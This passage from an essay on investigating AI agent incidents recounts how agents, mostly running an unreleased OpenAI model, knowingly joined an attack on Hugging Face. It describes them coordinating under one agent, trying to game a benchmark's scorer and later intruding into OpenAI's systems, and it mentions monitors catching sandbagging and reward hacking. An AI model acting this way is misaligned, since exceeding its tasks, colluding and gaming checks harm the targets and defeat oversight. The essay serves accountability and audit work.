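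The investigators think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But they had six days, and without AI to read the records, the investigation would have been much smaller. The findings based on counts and repeated searches are probably more reliable than the accounts of individual agents, some of which the investigators couldn't verify by hand.

### What the investigation established

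The investigators used the transcripts to answer most of the questions they had agreed on with OpenAI. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended for release. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. They also organised themselves, and in a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received work directly or indirectly from one coordinating agent. With so few runs, the true share could be between about 17% and 48%.

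Many agents looked for ways to cheat partly because the benchmark had given them impossible tasks. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

The reasoning traces also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported in July that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that most wanted to find out how the benchmark scored them. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject improper solutions, but OpenAI wasn't using such a check. Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 automated actions in its own systems, but a list of those actions could hardly have revealed this false belief.

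### Scope, redactions and criticism

The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July 2026, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and repairs worked.

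Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the research model that most of the agents used. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either, so they couldn't run experiments such as giving the model a slightly different task to see whether it would still join an attack.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the investigation's general scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the reasoning traces to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. According to the investigators, anything else OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions is noted in the report.

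Some readers objected that an investigation can't be independent if the company under investigation sets the questions, selects the data and edits the result. They also worried that investigators who want to be invited again have a reason to be gentle. Wijk and colleagues partly accept the second point, writing that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, took no payment apart from the credits, and say OpenAI supplied more data whenever they pointed out gaps.

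The published findings were unflattering to OpenAI, which is some evidence that the terms didn't suppress the main results. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, finds that OpenAI's own technical report left most of the important questions unanswered and that the outside report revealed far more. The narrow scope is harder to defend, because readers can learn a great deal about what the agents did in one week but very little about why OpenAI's training produced agents that would do it.

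### Incident investigations, outside assessments and internal audits

METR had proposed a much broader investigation on 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it wanted developers to log all incidents in which agents act against people's intentions. It also wanted independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need complete transcripts or test environments, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved. They would also search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, developers would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

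Outside assessors can also examine a developer before anything goes wrong. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information about the agents they use internally. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

Some outside assessments are less thorough. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Reviewers working this way can find weak arguments in a document, but they can't check whether the company omitted a test with unfavorable results.

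Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

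OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

A routine internal audit has a smaller purpose. It checks whether an organisation's controls exist and work, mostly with records the organisation already has:

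| Review | Main records | Access | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's July proposal | Complete transcripts, test environments, training data | All models involved, staff | Weeks or months |
| Investigation by Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts, message board | Nine researchers, but not the main model | Six days, about $400,000 in credits |
| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues | One internal company report | No further access | Relatively lightweight |
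| METR's team at Anthropic | Internal information and tools | Similar to an employee's | Six people |
| Internal audit of the purchasing office | Permissions, approvals, bank statement, selected logs | The office's own systems | Perhaps one or two days a month |

The office's auditor needs a good way to choose which payments to examine. The office doesn't need to know how the vendor trained the model, and nobody would spend $400,000 on a wrong payment of 4,800 euros. Checking a random sample of 30 of the month's 300 payments would take about a day at 15 minutes each, but the sample would have only a one in ten chance of including the wrong one. Even if all 30 were correct, up to about 10% of the agent's payments could still be wrong.

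It would be better to examine every payment to a new account, every transfer just below the approval limit and every difference between the bank statement and the log. This would have found the wrong payment at the end of September, before the supplier complained. A small random sample is still worth adding, because targeted searches miss problems nobody has thought to look for. The first set of transcripts at OpenAI had the same weakness.

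If the office rents its agents, the auditor also depends on the supplier for some logs. Each year, she could ask the supplier for the full records of two or three payments, without saying in advance which ones. A supplier that takes six weeks to find them, or can't find them at all, would be little help in investigating a fraud.

### Does documentation improve a review?

Seeing how a record could help in one case is easier than showing that a particular set of records makes reviewers more accurate in general. Ezell and colleagues base their recommendations on safety methods and cases such as EchoLeak, but did not test whether investigators who have the recommended records find more causes or find them faster.

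A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether additional records help reviewers find the cause of an incident. Researchers could create incidents with known causes and give half of the reviewers only the transcripts and the other half the tool inventory, change log and messages between agents as well. They could then measure how often each group found the right cause and how confident it was when wrong. The additional records might even make reviewers less accurate if reviewers find a plausible cause early and stop looking.

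In experiments, Dai and colleagues' mechanical comparison detected altered records far better than human readers did, and reasoning traces helped METR's monitors much more with sandbagging than with reward hacking. A record that helps answer one question can thus be nearly useless for another, and its value also depends on how reviewers use it.

In the Hugging Face investigation, the same people reviewed the same incident three times, each time with more complete data. At first they thought "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of one of the agents' projects. In the third review they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of the coordinating agent. Without knowing this, a reviewer could easily miss how much of the work one agent had assigned.

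Wijk and colleagues say that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to expand and revise the report. The additional transcripts were only part of the reason, since the investigators also had more time, more conversations with staff and, by the end, permission to run ten times as much AI analysis per minute. But they could not have traced messages to particular agents without those agents' transcripts.

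One commentator found the outside report much more informative than OpenAI's own account, even though OpenAI had access to at least as many records. Documentation alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. The contrast suggests that it also matters who reads the records, which questions they may ask and what they are free to publish.

### The objection that documentation becomes paperwork

Once an organisation has to produce a document, people may write it to satisfy an auditor, copy last year's answers and never look at it again. A complete file can then make an agent seem safer than it is. For example, the purchasing office's capability record correctly listed untested bank details and a missing rule before the fraud, but nobody acted on either.

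Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, considers outside verification and auditing valuable but thinks much of the discussion gets ahead of the science (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Companies don't make standardised claims about safety that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. An auditor could certify that a company had followed its procedures without learning whether those procedures work.

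This is a strong argument against treating an audit certificate as proof that an advanced model is safe. It is weaker for the purchasing office, where many of the important claims are easy to check. An auditor can check whether the scaffold blocked transfers above 5,000 euros and use the bank statement to see where the money went.

Legal risk can also make records less informative. Ezell and colleagues note that organisations are unsure how far they could be liable for what they record about incidents, which discourages thorough reporting. A manager who expects a lawyer to read the capability record may write the safer "performance is monitored" instead of "changed bank details not tested", and a reviewer then can't see what was left untested.

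An office can reduce the problem by having software generate as many records as possible. Logs, fingerprints and copies of messages take little work once set up, and they exist whether or not anyone expects an audit. People then have to write only what software can't record, such as the purpose of a permission, the reason for a limit and the cases nobody has tested. Each untested case should have a person responsible for it and a date by which that person must test it, forbid it or accept the risk.

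The office could also hold a short exercise every few months. Someone who didn't build the agents would pick a payment at random and try to explain it from the records alone, including where the account number came from and who authorised the transfer. If she can't within an hour, the office knows which record is missing or hard to find. If a form hasn't helped in several exercises, and no law or contract requires it, the office could reasonably stop filling it in.
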